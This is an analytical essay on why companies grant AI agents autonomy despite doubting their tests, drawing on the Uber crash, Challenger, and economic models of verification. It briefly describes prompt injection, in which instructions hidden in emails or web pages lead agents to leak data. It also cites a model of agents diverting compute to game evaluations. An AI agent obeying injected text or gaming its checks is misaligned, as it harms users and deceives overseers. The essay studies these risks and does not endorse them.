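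This reply explains individual approvals better than it explains company policy. Skitka's students had to respond within seconds while controlling a joystick, whereas a company can take weeks to decide whether to remove its approval step. Inattention can explain why an engineer approves a faulty change, but it does not directly explain why managers decide that nobody needs to approve changes. Managers might misread a long run of careless approvals as proof of quality, but none of these experiments tested that.

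Another reply is that the people who doubt the tests may not be the ones who set the level of autonomy. An engineer who investigates failures knows which faults the evaluation misses, while an executive may see only a pass rate. In VentureBeat's July and August surveys, respondents with the final say on AI purchases were more willing than average to allow unreviewed changes. That is consistent with this reply, but it does not show that they trusted the tests more, since they may have known about the weaknesses and accepted the risk.

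If executives do set the policy, an engineer's automation bias explains less of the gap. Kahn and colleagues draw this distinction for armies, arguing that if standard procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the cause is the senior leaders' decision, not the bias of the soldier who obeys. Explaining the gap would then require explaining why the leaders chose that procedure, and experiments on individual users provide little evidence about this.

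Another possibility is that managers distrust the automation but trust its human supervisors too much. They can then grant autonomy while believing that a human will catch whatever the tests miss. Uber's 2018 crash is a well-documented example.

### Uber's fatal crash in 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the NTSB found that drug use may have impaired her judgement. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with one operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

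The system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not predict her path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the operator time to take over. After that second, a crash was unavoidable, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if doing so would only soften the impact.

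Records from a streaming service showed that a television programme had been playing on the operator's phone throughout the trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, which the NTSB judged would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

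The investigators called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. But streaming a programme was also a deliberate breach of company rules, so complacency is only part of the explanation. Green, in *Death By Uber 4*, objects to the term because he thinks it blames the operator, when so many uneventful trips would inevitably erode anyone's vigilance. If he is right, Uber's managers should have expected their operators to become less vigilant.

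Uber originally put two people in each car. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the second person's duties included identifying abnormal driving, calling out road signs and helping to navigate. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to one operator, after installing a tablet that made it easier to record events. The company told investigators that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to look away from the road at times to use the tablet.

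Uber also switched off another safeguard, Volvo's own emergency braking, during automated driving to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations later suggested that this braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their reviews caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy, and Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Uber therefore had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed footage of the operator in the crash, who had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

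The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's managers expected the experimental driving system to fail, so they put an operator in the car. They granted the system autonomy on public roads because they relied on her, and they kept relying on her after removing her colleague. A survey of their trust in the software could have found plenty of doubt and still missed their misplaced confidence in the operator, which mattered most. The managers left her with a monitoring task that people do badly, which is close to what Parasuraman and Riley call abuse of automation.

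It is less certain that the second operator would have prevented the crash. The NTSB thought a second person provided an extra chance to spot a hazard and reminded the driver of her responsibilities. In Skitka's experiment, however, a second crew member did not reduce errors. But both people in those pairs were trying to pay attention, while the Uber driver was watching television, which a colleague in the next seat might have discouraged. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and installed cameras that sent an immediate alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

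Overconfidence in human supervisors cannot explain every case in the surveys. A company that releases changes on evaluation results alone has no reviewer to trust too much before release. Its managers may still be counting on engineers or customers to notice a bad change afterwards, but the monitoring at about half of the organisations in VentureBeat's June survey would not alert engineers to a wrong answer.

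## The view that organisations get used to weak assurance

Deference can explain why one engineer approves a faulty change, but a company must also set a standard for how good its checks must be. On this view, that standard slips gradually. Sociologists call this normalisation of deviance. A group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Suppose the online retailer's engineers agree to release a billing change only if it passes all 400 test cases. One change fails two cases. An engineer looks into the failures and decides they are harmless, and the release goes well. The next change fails three, and the team cites the earlier release to justify releasing this one. A year later the team routinely releases changes that fail ten cases, although nobody proposed that limit.

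### Damage to the space shuttle's seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint in the shuttle's booster rockets. The rings in one joint failed to seal that day, and hot gas burned through.

According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings. A 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure, though Thiokol had predicted it would close. NASA engineers objected to the design in writing in 1978 and 1979, but NASA kept it. Damage then began to appear on rings recovered after flights.

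| Flight | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Erosion 0.053 inches deep on a primary ring | Tested the protective putty; did not report the damage to the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted erosion up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches, because a ring with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed in a laboratory |
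| January 1985 | Soot beyond a primary ring after a cold launch, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985 | A primary ring that had never sealed, with 0.171 inches of erosion, and erosion of the secondary ring | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for every later flight |

The April damage was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, explained that the calculation applied only if the primary ring sealed. NASA concluded that the leak check before launch had used too little pressure to reveal the bad seal, so it raised the pressure.

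But engineers at both organisations knew that a high-pressure leak check could blow holes in the putty, and that hot gas could reach the rings through them. The check was meant to show that the seals worked, but it was probably helping to damage them. As NASA raised the pressure in the nozzle joints from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12% to 56% and then 88%.

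### Vaughan's explanation

The Commission's report on Challenger suggested that managers under pressure to launch on time had broken rules and knowingly taken a risk. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she began with the same belief and chose the case as an example of organisational misconduct. In the thirteenth month of her research, she compared three of the most controversial "violations" with NASA's written procedures and found that all three complied with them.

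The waivers are the clearest example. Members of the Commission thought Mulloy had ignored the launch constraint. But at NASA, a constraint meant a problem needed an extra review before launch, and a waiver was a signed record that engineers had done the review and justified an exception. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had alarmed the Commission, appeared in the paperwork for many other shuttle parts. NASA required engineers to judge whether the risks that remained after all their precautions were acceptable.

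The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the launches to Russian roulette. Vaughan rejects the comparison because the engineers did not think they were gambling. They analysed the damage after each flight, believed they understood it, and saw the next shuttle return safely. Their first decision to accept erosion set a numerical standard, and each success made that decision a stronger precedent. The pattern of damage also misled them. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes the signals as mixed, because a damaged flight might be followed by a clean one; weak, because an unusual launch seemed unlikely to recur; or routine, because frequent damage came to look like normal operation.

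Budget and schedule pressure made it normal for managers and engineers to trade some safety for lower cost. The review process then hid how uncertain their judgements were. At the lowest level, engineers argued all day over thick packages of charts, but the top-level review got two pages and ten minutes. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that senior managers missed how serious the problem was without anyone having to conceal it.

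Her claim that people followed the rules is stronger for the waivers than for everything else. The Commission found that NASA's rules required the booster managers to report the launch constraint to more senior managers, who apparently never heard of it.

Not everyone had come to accept the damage, either. Vaughan argues that when the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a July 1985 memo, he was using NASA's standard label for a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. But Boisjoly also called the decision to keep flying "mistakenly accepted" and wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. An organisation can therefore normalise a hazard that still worries some of its engineers, much as a company can rely on a test that its engineers distrust.

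In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, the NASA engineer Jones argues that managers during the Apollo programme stopped estimating the risk of accidents because the predictions were so alarming, and that the shuttle's designers therefore accepted a high and unknown risk from the start. If so, NASA's standard was too low before any O-ring eroded. A company that began using AI agents last year may also have started with too low a standard, rather than departed from a strict one.

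### Drift under cost and workload pressure

The safety researcher Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, offered a more general model, in which standards can slip without anyone examining a warning sign and deciding to accept it. People can vary how they do their jobs within three limits: the company must stay solvent, the workload must be manageable, and the work must be safe. Managers push for lower costs, and staff look for ways to save effort. As people try small variations and keep the ones that help, their work tends to move towards the safety limit.

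Organisations may not notice that their assurance has weakened, because a well-designed system has several layers of protection and losing one has no visible effect. Suppose the retailer's engineers cut the evaluation from 400 cases to 250 to save time. Customer support stops spot-checking refunds because it assumes the evaluation covers them, and the finance team investigates only large discrepancies. Each team relies on the others, and nothing goes wrong until a fault gets past all three.

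Rasmussen found this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. People in different parts of the shipping company had each tried to cut costs, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. A computer simulation, *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, reproduces the drift he described. This shows that these pressures are enough to produce drift in principle, but not how often it happens in real companies.

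### Experiments on near misses

A near miss is an event in which luck helped to prevent a failure. It should usually serve as a warning, but Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count near misses as successes and so feel safer. Managers may calculate the same odds as before, even though the risk feels lower to them.

In one of Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, two groups of students made daily operating decisions in a simulation that included estimates of wheel damage. Both groups received data on failures, but only one also received a final paragraph about near misses. People who learn of near misses in this way tend to make riskier choices than people who do not. The information itself probably causes the difference, since nothing else separates the groups. But a student in a short simulation has no colleagues, budget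 or review board, so the experiment supports only one link in Vaughan's account.

In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people tend to take more risk after a near miss if they see it as a disaster that did not happen, but become more careful if they see it as a disaster that almost happened. If an agent deletes the retailer's invoices and an engineer restores them from a backup that happened to have been made that morning, the team could record either that the backup worked or that the company nearly lost its invoices.

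Evidence from outside the laboratory is also mixed. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, describes a study of two hurricanes in 1996. Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, but the researchers found no sign that this false alarm had made residents less willing to evacuate for Hurricane Fran later that year.

### Tests kept for appearance

Normalisation starts with a check that people take seriously and then loosen, but in other organisations the check may never have governed the work. In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because regulators, customers and other organisations expect them to. When a procedure would get in the way, an organisation can keep it for appearance and do the work without relying on it. This practice, called decoupling, gives managers a reason not to inspect the procedure too closely.

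Engineers normally closed a problem in NASA's tracking system once they had fixed it and verified the fix. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem while a task force was still looking for a solution. When the Commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before Challenger's launch, NASA staff recorded the problem as closed. Mulloy called the entry a mistake, but because of it the launch constraint did not come up as an open problem in the final review.

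A similar mismatch existed before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* reports that NASA described a safety programme in which any employee could stop work at the slightest sign of trouble. In practice, safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do that analysis.

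Decoupling would explain why a company might buy an evaluation tool it does not rely on. The purchase may satisfy a customer's security questionnaire or a board member's question, whether or not anyone uses the results. Bloomfield warns of a similar problem in safety engineering, where assurance work can turn into producing documents instead of supporting sound judgement. In VentureBeat's July survey, companies choosing evaluation tools increasingly put ease of integration ahead of cost. That preference would suit a buyer who wanted a tool mainly for show, but a tool that is easy to integrate is also more likely to be used.

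A failing score stops a release at the retailer, so its evaluation is not decoupled. It would be decoupled if managers regularly released changes that had failed. Records of how often managers overrule a failing score would help to distinguish companies that keep a test for show from those that distrust a test but still obey it.

### Applications to AI

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to language models in Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He uses "normalization of deviance" to mean a gradual, systemic over-reliance on the models' output, especially in agents. One of his main concerns is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page.

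According to a summary of the Embrace The Red essay, Rehberger's evidence is that Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledge such weaknesses and still release agents that could leak data or wipe a hard drive. He argues that companies mistake the absence of successful attacks for security and skip protections such as human oversight to move faster. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, shares the concern and wonders whether anyone will act before an attack causes serious, visible economic harm.

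This evidence shows that AI companies release products despite knowing the hazards, but not that their standards have slipped. Showing that would require a record of what they once refused to release and later allowed. A company that publishes a warning and then releases the product may have weighed the risk and accepted it. Willison describes deviance as ignoring safety protocols, but the NASA engineers in Vaughan's account mostly followed theirs. If AI companies resemble NASA, an auditor who looks only for broken rules could find nothing wrong.

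Luu (2015) made a similar case about software companies in *Normalization of deviance*, long before AI agents, using anecdotes from his own career and elsewhere. These anecdotes make it plausible that programmers get used to bad practices, but they cannot show how common this is.

### Companies with failures and the August retreat

Normalisation could explain why, in VentureBeat's July survey, companies whose tests had missed a failure were moving faster to remove human review. NASA's engineers also knew that the seals were flawed, but they came to tolerate more damage. A company might likewise decide that an occasional wrong refund is a normal part of running agents, and keep giving them more freedom.

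That explanation holds only if the failures came before the decision to move faster, and the survey does not show which came first. It also depends on how a company sees its failures. NASA kept flying with eroded seals but stopped flights after it lost Challenger. A company that saw an overcharged customer as an accident rather than a tolerable fault should have slowed down.

Simple drift is a weaker explanation for August, when more companies expected to keep human approval than in July. If each uneventful month makes weak checking seem more normal, fewer companies should have expected to keep approval. But companies pulled back mostly in their plans, so drift could still affect the permissions they had already granted, since each one sets a precedent.

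Rasmussen's model also allows for reversals. He described safety campaigns as a push against cost pressure that works only while it continues. This fits NASA's history after Challenger. According to Vaughan, NASA at first received more money and hired more safety staff, then reduced that staff again after budget cuts. If publicity or a safety campaign caused the August retreat, companies should return to removing approvals as attention fades. If they do not, drift is a poor explanation of their policies. Without such a prediction, the theory could fit any survey result, because any rise in autonomy could be attributed to drift and any fall to a campaign.

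NASA also did not drift on every problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) notes that NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, when wiring faults or cracked parts had an obvious link to losing a shuttle. Drift is therefore most likely where the warning signs are ambiguous. A company might stop using an agent that wipes a customer database but keep using one that gives slightly wrong refunds.

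### Recognising drift before an accident

Critics can object that "drift" is easy to see only after an accident. Investigators know which part failed, so they trace its history and find a series of bad decisions. Vaughan reports that more than 700 shuttle parts were in the same top risk category as the booster joints, and that engineers labelled risks "acceptable" throughout the programme. If they accepted small faults in many parts that never failed, accepting a fault was ordinary engineering, and the O-ring decisions look different mainly because of how they ended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board similarly considers Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette possible only in hindsight.

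Some of the evidence was available before Challenger's last launch, however. The April 1985 erosion was far beyond the calculated maximum. The effect of cold was also visible in NASA's flight records, and Challenger's joints were at 31°F for that launch. The night before, managers compared temperatures only for flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but only three incidents in the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer.

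Drift is easier to identify if an organisation writes down its limit and its reasons before it sees the results. Later changes to the limit can be legitimate. Thiokol's tests with hot gas eventually showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches of erosion instead of 0.095, which was a good reason to revise that figure. Similarly, if the retailer tolerates more failed cases because engineers have shown that some cases were faulty, it has learned something about its test, but it is drifting if it does so because the last ten releases caused no complaints.

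Vaughan could trace how NASA's limits changed because the Commission had the power to demand the documents, which gave her more than 122,000 pages. VentureBeat's surveys asked companies about their current policies and plans, so the answers cannot show whether a company's limit has changed, or why.

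## The view that skipping verification pays

A company may know that its test is weak and still rely on it, because better checking would cost more than the company expects to save. This can happen even if no one trusts the test or has grown used to its faults. The company gains from releasing changes quickly, but when a change goes wrong, customers and others bear part of the harm, which economists call an externality.

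### The decision to check or skip

Suppose an engineer at the online retailer can check a billing change in five minutes, at a cost of $5. The change has a 0.5% chance of containing an error that would do $2,000 of harm, and the check would catch it. The check therefore prevents $10 of harm on average, twice what it costs.

But the retailer bears 30% of the harm, or $600 per error, mostly in refunds and staff time. Customers bear the other $1,400 through bank charges, wasted time and overpayments they never notice. Each check costs the retailer $5 but prevents only $3 of its own losses, so the retailer skips it. Over 10,000 such changes, the retailer saves $50,000 on checking and loses $30,000 to errors, while its customers lose $70,000.

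A company that considers only its own costs will check when the share of the harm it bears, multiplied by the chance of an error and the size of the harm, exceeds the cost of the check. Here, checking starts to pay when the retailer bears half of the harm. Liability, competition and delay change the result in different ways:

| Situation | Check saves the retailer | Check costs the retailer | Share of harm at which checking pays |
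|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer bears 30% of the harm | $3.00 | $5 | 50% |
| A liability rule raises its share to 60% | $6.00 | $5 | 50% |
| Its share is 60%, but checking lets a faster rival take $4 of profit | $6.00 | $9 | 90% |
| Its share is 60%, but it pays compensation three years later | $3.47 | $5 | 86% |

The last row assumes that the retailer discounts future costs by 20% a year. Customers suffer the harm immediately, but the retailer gives less weight to a bill that arrives in three years.

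Competition can lead companies to skip checks that they would all prefer to make. Suppose two retailers each bear 60% of the harm, so a $5 check saves each of them $6, and whichever releases first takes $4 of profit from the other. If both check, each gains $1. If only one skips the check, it releases first and gains $4, while the other loses $3. Whatever its rival does, each retailer does better by skipping, so both skip and neither gains anything.

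Even a company that bore all the harm should skip some checks. At the same hourly rate, a careful half-hour reading of the change would cost $30 and prevent only $10 of harm. In the original example, the externality changes the decision only for checks that cost between $3 and $10.

### Four zones of work

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply a similar comparison to a whole economy moving towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Their model gives each task a cost to automate and a cost to verify. Companies automate a task when an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. More tasks meet this condition as computing power and recorded knowledge grow.

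The cost to verify is the verifier's wage multiplied by the task's feedback latency and divided by the verifier's experience. Feedback latency is the time until the true result becomes clear, which is milliseconds for some programming errors and years for an investment in a start-up. This wait adds to the cost even if the check takes minutes, because the verifier remains responsible for any undetected error in the meantime. Experience helps experts foresee the result, but they charge more. If an engineer with twice the experience costs three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

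A company also has a verification budget, the most it will pay to check a task. Catalini and colleagues use the wage and this budget to divide work into four zones. Suppose the retailer has ten tasks:

| Zone | Cheap to automate? | Affordable to verify? | Example | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Industrial | Yes | Yes | Correcting the layout of an invoice | 3 |
| Runaway Risk | Yes | No | Rewriting tax rules whose errors appear only at a year-end audit | 4 |
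| Human Artisan | No | Yes | Persuading a supplier to correct a bill | 2 |
| Pure Tacit | No | No | Choosing which countries to enter | 1 |

Agents can do seven of these ten tasks more cheaply than people, and people can affordably verify five. Catalini and colleagues call the difference, two tasks in ten, the measurability gap. The gap understates the problem here, because companies would automate four tasks without an affordable check. The two Human Artisan tasks, which people can affordably verify but agents can't do more cheaply, reduce the gap without making any agent's work safer. Catalini and colleagues accept that the gap can be negative, and treat the work in the Runaway Risk zone as the source of the danger.

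They estimate the resulting externality by multiplying the amount of work agents do by the share that nobody verifies and the share that departs from what people intended. If agents do each of the retailer's seven automated tasks 100 times, 400 of the 700 results are unverified. If 10% of those depart from what the retailer intended, the retailer has 40 bad results that look good. An example would be code that passes every functional test but contains a hidden security flaw.

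A task's zone also depends on who bears the harm. The retailer's five-minute check costs $5, but the retailer would pay at most $3 for it, so the change falls in the Runaway Risk zone. If the retailer bore all the harm, it would pay up to $10, and the same change would move to the Safe Industrial zone without any improvement in the agent or the test.

### Results and assumptions in the model

Some of the results follow from ordinary cost-minimisation. A company that weighs its spending on verification against the harm it will have to pay for will spend more on verification if it bears more of the harm. It will also spend more if it uses more agents, because more work is at risk, and less if its agents follow human intentions more closely.

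Catalini and colleagues add two reasons why companies may check too little. Verification produces tools and safety knowledge that other companies can use, so the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Buyers may also be unable to tell carefully checked work from unchecked work. Sellers who check then struggle to charge more, and cheaper sellers can drive them out.

The prediction that unverified work will spread relies on stronger assumptions. In the simplest version of the model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by computing power, so enough computing power makes every task cheap to automate. The model also assumes that the human experience needed for verification will shrink as agents take over the routine work that trains junior staff, unless companies pay for other practice. Catalini and colleagues take wages, verification budgets and the growth of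 computing power as given. They leave the full mathematical treatment of several extensions, including the one on companies underpaying for verification, to a later version.

Verification may become easier too. Catalini and colleagues note that a mathematical proof can be much easier to check than to find, and that better monitoring tools let experts judge an agent's work faster. They are more sceptical of using AI to check AI, because two similar models may make the same mistakes. Their analysis also assumes a penalty for these shared errors, but does not estimate its size.

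Companies do not necessarily buy too little verification, even when errors harm other companies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models companies whose agents can divert computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as gaming an evaluation. Owners can pay for verification that makes this less rewarding to the agent. An owner who does so gets more useful work from its agents, but when all owners do so, they compete for the same workers and wages rise, which makes the agents' useful work less profitable than each owner had expected.

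Pinter finds that owners buy slightly too much verification if diversion creates no risk to the wider economy. If it does, verification also protects everyone else, and owners may buy too much or too little. In that case, though, moving a little spending from extra AI capacity to verification improves welfare in the model. This supports part of Catalini and colleagues' argument, since a company can spend enough on verification when that spending is considered alone, yet too much on agents relative to it. Pinter's numerical examples are illustrative, so they do not show how large either effect is in practice.

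### Costs divided between workers and employers

The same problem can arise inside a company, because an engineer who skips a check seldom suffers all the consequences of an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task personally, hand it to AI and check the result, or hand it over without checking. The worker chooses the option with the best balance of reward, blame and effort.

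In one of their numerical examples, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, and the worker succeeds in 75% of attempts to redo a task. If redoing it takes the worker 2.5 units of effort, a check that always found the AI's errors would be worth about 2.8 units to the worker and 6.6 to the employer. The worker would therefore skip a check that took three units of effort, even though the employer would want it done.

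This result can occur without automation bias, even when the worker knows exactly how often the AI fails. Telling such a worker to verify would have little effect unless it changed the effort or the penalty, so the failure of Skitka's "Verify" message does not by itself distinguish bias from a reasonable decision to save effort.

Huang and colleagues also find that small differences in ability can change behaviour abruptly. In their model, the net benefit of delegation is proportional to the amount of work delegated, so a worker usually does best by delegating everything or nothing. A slightly better AI can therefore lead a worker to switch to delegating everything. Some workers then check so little that the employer ends up worse off than before the AI improved.

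### When changes outnumber reviewers

Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that careful review can become impossible even if everyone wants to do it. They compare how fast agents produce decisions that need approval with how fast people can understand them. Suppose an engineer spends six hours a day reviewing changes and needs half an hour to verify each one, for a total of 12. If agents send 120 a day, the engineer has three minutes for each, which is enough to see that the evaluation passed but not to work out what the code does.

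The engineer can still click "approve", and the company's records look the same as if the engineer had read every line. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, in which nobody who has the authority to approve a decision also has the capacity to understand it. They list five conditions under which it arises:

- Agents can produce decisions faster than any fixed number of people can verify them.
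- Each decision requires a person's formal approval.
- Nobody is responsible for a batch of decisions as a whole.
- The organisation puts speed ahead of thorough checking.
- The organisation assigns authority for each decision to an individual.

They argue that, under these conditions, reliance on proxy signals such as test scores is "not a cognitive bias but a structural necessity". An alert, sceptical engineer would have the same three minutes as a complacent one. Better tools and training can help an engineer handle more changes, but agents can always produce more.

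Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that adding automated checks makes the vacuum worse. If the retailer responds to a bad release with 20 new tests, the engineer sees 20 more passing results but has no more time to read the code. Reading code gradually becomes a smaller part of review, and engineers become less able to do it. The argument concerns whether anyone understands a decision, not how often decisions are wrong, so the new tests might still reduce the number of faulty releases.

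The engineer cannot read all 120 changes, but could read 12 properly and leave 108 waiting. The fourth condition makes this unlikely, since managers who put speed first will not accept the queue. "Structural necessity" is therefore accurate for the engineer but less so for the company, which chose how many changes its agents would produce and how many reviewers to employ. The economic view helps to explain that choice.

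Romanchuk and Bondar offer a conceptual argument with schematic examples and no measurements. They say that the ratio at which review stops working depends on the company and that they do not need to estimate it. Their argument may show that such a ratio exists under their conditions, but it does not show that any particular company has passed it. They also limit the argument to decisions that are irreversible or have serious consequences if wrong, so it may not apply to many of the low-risk changes that companies in VentureBeat's surveys release without review.

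They see three options. A company can limit its agents to as many decisions as people can verify, make someone responsible for whole batches or systems, or let the system act alone and accept liability for the results. A company that releases changes based on evaluation results alone is letting the system act alone, as in the third option. Whether it has also accepted liability depends on who pays when a change goes wrong.

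### Evidence of competitive pressure

Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) describes a survey of 804 senior decision-makers at companies that were running AI agents and had annual revenue of at least $500 million. Of these respondents, 90% said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them, and 98% had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent. Nine in ten expected more incidents regardless of the safeguards they put in place.

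Economist Enterprise attributes the pace of deployment to competitive pressure, but the 90% figure shows only that deployment was faster than security review. A company with no serious competitor could give the same answer because it has a small security team or an overenthusiastic executive. Rubrik, which supported the research, sells software for monitoring agents and undoing their mistakes, so it benefits if companies are worried about agents.

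Catalini makes a similar argument about competition. According to MIT Sloan, he argues that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to succeed because companies are under too much pressure to deploy it. This is an economist's judgement rather than a measurement. Better evidence would compare companies with many rivals and companies with few, or show whether a company restores checks when its rivals slow down.

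Uber's switch from two operators to one in each test car is a clearer example of a company saving on supervision while someone else bore much of the risk, since the woman who died in Tempe had no say in the change. But Uber's managers may have thought the new tablet let one person do both jobs almost as safely.

### Losses that companies bear themselves

The economic view is weaker where a company pays for most of its own mistakes. In Economist Enterprise's survey, executives named regulatory fines, supply chain disruption, lost revenue and damage to reputation as the areas most vulnerable to agent incidents. All four can cost the company money, so executives expect their companies to bear at least some of the harm.

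Damage to its reputation could change the retailer's decision. If each error also drove away customers worth $400 in future profit, the loss per error would rise from $600 to $1,000 and the $5 check would break even. But customers will leave over an error only if they notice it and know who caused it, and a customer who is overcharged by a few cents each month may never do either.

Contracts can cover losses that reputation misses. A business customer might insist on full compensation from the retailer, in which case the check would save the retailer $10. Insurers can also give companies a reason to verify by charging less to those with good checks. But an insurer that charges everyone the same premium removes part of the reason to verify, because it pays for the errors whether or not the company checks.

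Some companies have reportedly restored human review after damaging failures. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* relays a Financial Times report that Amazon had linked a series of incidents to changes made with AI assistance. Junior and mid-level engineers then reportedly needed a senior engineer's approval for such changes. Amazon disputed this, telling Fortune (2026) that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, that none involved AI-written code, and that it did not require the senior approvals.

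If the Financial Times report is right, Amazon's response fits the economic view, because Amazon loses sales as soon as its shop goes down. Uber also restored the second operator after its fatal crash. Neither case shows what companies do when most of the harm falls on other people and attracts little notice, which is when, on this view, companies would check least.

VentureBeat's July survey is harder to reconcile with the idea that losses make companies more careful. Companies whose tests had missed a failure were moving faster than the others to drop human review. They may have been spending more on automated tests while cutting human approval, or customers may have borne most of the losses. VentureBeat asked whether a failure had reached a customer, but did not report who paid for it.

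## The view that the autonomy is justified without trusted tests

The three explanations so far treat the autonomy-assurance gap as a problem caused by psychology, habit or incentives. The fourth view is that a company can often sensibly grant autonomy while doubting its tests. If an agent's mistakes are small, easy to spot and easy to undo, the company could lose more by waiting for a test that everyone trusts than it would from the mistakes.

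### Limiting the damage

Anthropic, which earns money when companies use its agents, argues for much of this view in its study of agent autonomy. It says overseers don't need to approve every action as long as they can step in when it matters. In its sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of all calls appeared irreversible.

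A test before release is then only one source of confidence. The online retailer could let an agent rearrange web pages but give it no access to payments. It could also keep the previous version of each page and watch for a sudden drop in sales. The average loss from a change is roughly:

chance that the change is faulty and passes the test × (harm per minute × minutes until someone undoes it + harm that nobody can undo)

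Permissions, monitoring and rollback can reduce the harm from a faulty release even if testing never improves, whereas a better test only makes such a release less likely.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, describes a system of this kind. An allowlist specifies commands the agent may always run, and a sandbox isolates the agent so its commands cannot affect other systems. Together they cover many commands, so an automated classifier has to check only a small share of actions.

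Waiting for a person also leaves problems unfixed for longer. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion article by Markus Nispel, describes a hypothetical agent that finds a network fault at 2 a.m., confirms that its repair stays within set limits and applies it without waiting for an engineer to wake up.

### Reversible and permanent errors

Suppose the retailer runs two agents, each of which makes 40 faulty changes in every 1,000. One agent rearranges products on the website. Its test is poor, but an engineer can restore the old page within ten minutes. The other agent deletes customer accounts that look inactive. Its test is much better, but nobody can recover an account it deletes by mistake.

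| Per 1,000 changes | Website agent | Deletion agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 40 | 40 |
| Share of faults the test catches | 50% | 95% |
| Faults released | 20 | 2 |
| Harm per released fault | $600 ($60 a minute for 10 minutes) | $20,000 |
| Total harm | $12,000 | $40,000 |

The poorly tested agent does less than a third as much harm. To match it through testing alone, the retailer would need a deletion test that caught 98.5% of faults. It might be cheaper to hide deleted accounts for 30 days before erasing them, so that customers have time to complain. Most of the errors would then be reversible without a better test.

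The website agent's advantage depends on how fast someone notices its mistakes. If monitoring misses one of the 20 faults and the faulty page stays up for eight hours, that fault costs $28,800. The website agent's total then rises to $40,200, slightly more than the deletion agent's.

### Checking the safeguards

A monitoring alert is the result of a test, so the retailer needs evidence that its monitoring works. Cursor had to build evaluations for its classifier. When its engineers ran the same case repeatedly, the classifier sometimes gave different verdicts. If it allowed an action six times and blocked it four times, the cause was usually an unclear policy or prompt.

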